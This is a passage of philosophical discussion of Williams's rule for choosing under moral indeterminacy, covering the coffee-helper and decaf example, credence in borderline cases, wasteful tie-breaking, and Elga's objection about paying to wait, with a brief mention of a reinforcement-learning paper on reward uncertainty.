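*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies that resemble Williams's random chooser, although it addresses ordinary uncertainty. The policies choose the best action under each possible reward function with a frequency proportional to that function's weight. Standard training settled on the most heavily weighted functions, and adding more randomness also produced actions that were bad under every possible reward function.

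Williams's rule forbids decaf, because stocking coffee is better if the woman is willing and clearing it out is better if she is reluctant. He accepts this kind of result. If no fact settles whether a patient is alive, his rule allows the best treatment or none, but not a cheap and mediocre one. *Classicism and Indeterminacy* makes a similar argument about belief. Suppose someone is half sure that a hidden patch is clearly red and half sure that it is a borderline case. That person's confidence that it is red should be 1 if borderline patches count as red and 0.5 if they don't, so a compromise of 0.75 is wrong either way.

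The argument is more convincing for belief than for coffee. Decaf is certainly not the best action, but it is sure to leave the woman better off, while each permitted action may leave her 10 worse off. In *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017), Williams says that a conscientious person will choose a clearly permissible action over one whose permissibility is indeterminate. For example, someone who has promised to bring a bird something blue should bring the blue spoon, not the greenish-blue fork. If the helper's duty is only to improve the woman's life, decaf is clearly permissible, like the spoon. It is forbidden only if the helper must always do what is best for her, so the ban on compromise comes from the demand to maximize as much as from the indeterminacy.

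Others reject the special treatment. *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning* (2017) defends maximizing expected moral value in unclear cases, though what this recommends depends on which theory of vagueness is true. Williams's rule can also permit pointless waste. Suppose the helper clears out the woman's coffee and can either give the tins to her sister or throw them away. She doesn't care which if she is a reluctant drinker, but would rather her sister had them if she is a willing one. The rule allows throwing them away because that is tied for best if she is reluctant, even though giving them to her sister is never worse and may be better. Adding a rule against such options would fix this.

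Adam Elga raised a harder problem. Suppose someone offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 to him, to wait five minutes before deciding. If he expects to choose at random later, waiting is worth 56 if he is Omega and −94 if he isn't, while deciding now could give him 100 or −90. Williams's rule therefore seems to forbid taking the money, even though waiting has no downside. One of Williams's replies is that choosing under indeterminacy can involve really making up one's mind. On each sharpening, Alpha can then assume that he will later choose what is best on that sharpening, so waiting is worth 101 or −89. This reply doesn't justify tossing a coin for the same few dollars, because tossing a coin doesn't involve making up one's mind.

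That distinction matters for a helper acting on someone else's life. Alpha is deciding about his own future, and his decision commits him. The coffee drinker can commit herself in the same way by deciding to be someone who is giving up coffee, and the helper can then follow her decision. A helper that picks an interpretation at random is not following any decision she has made.
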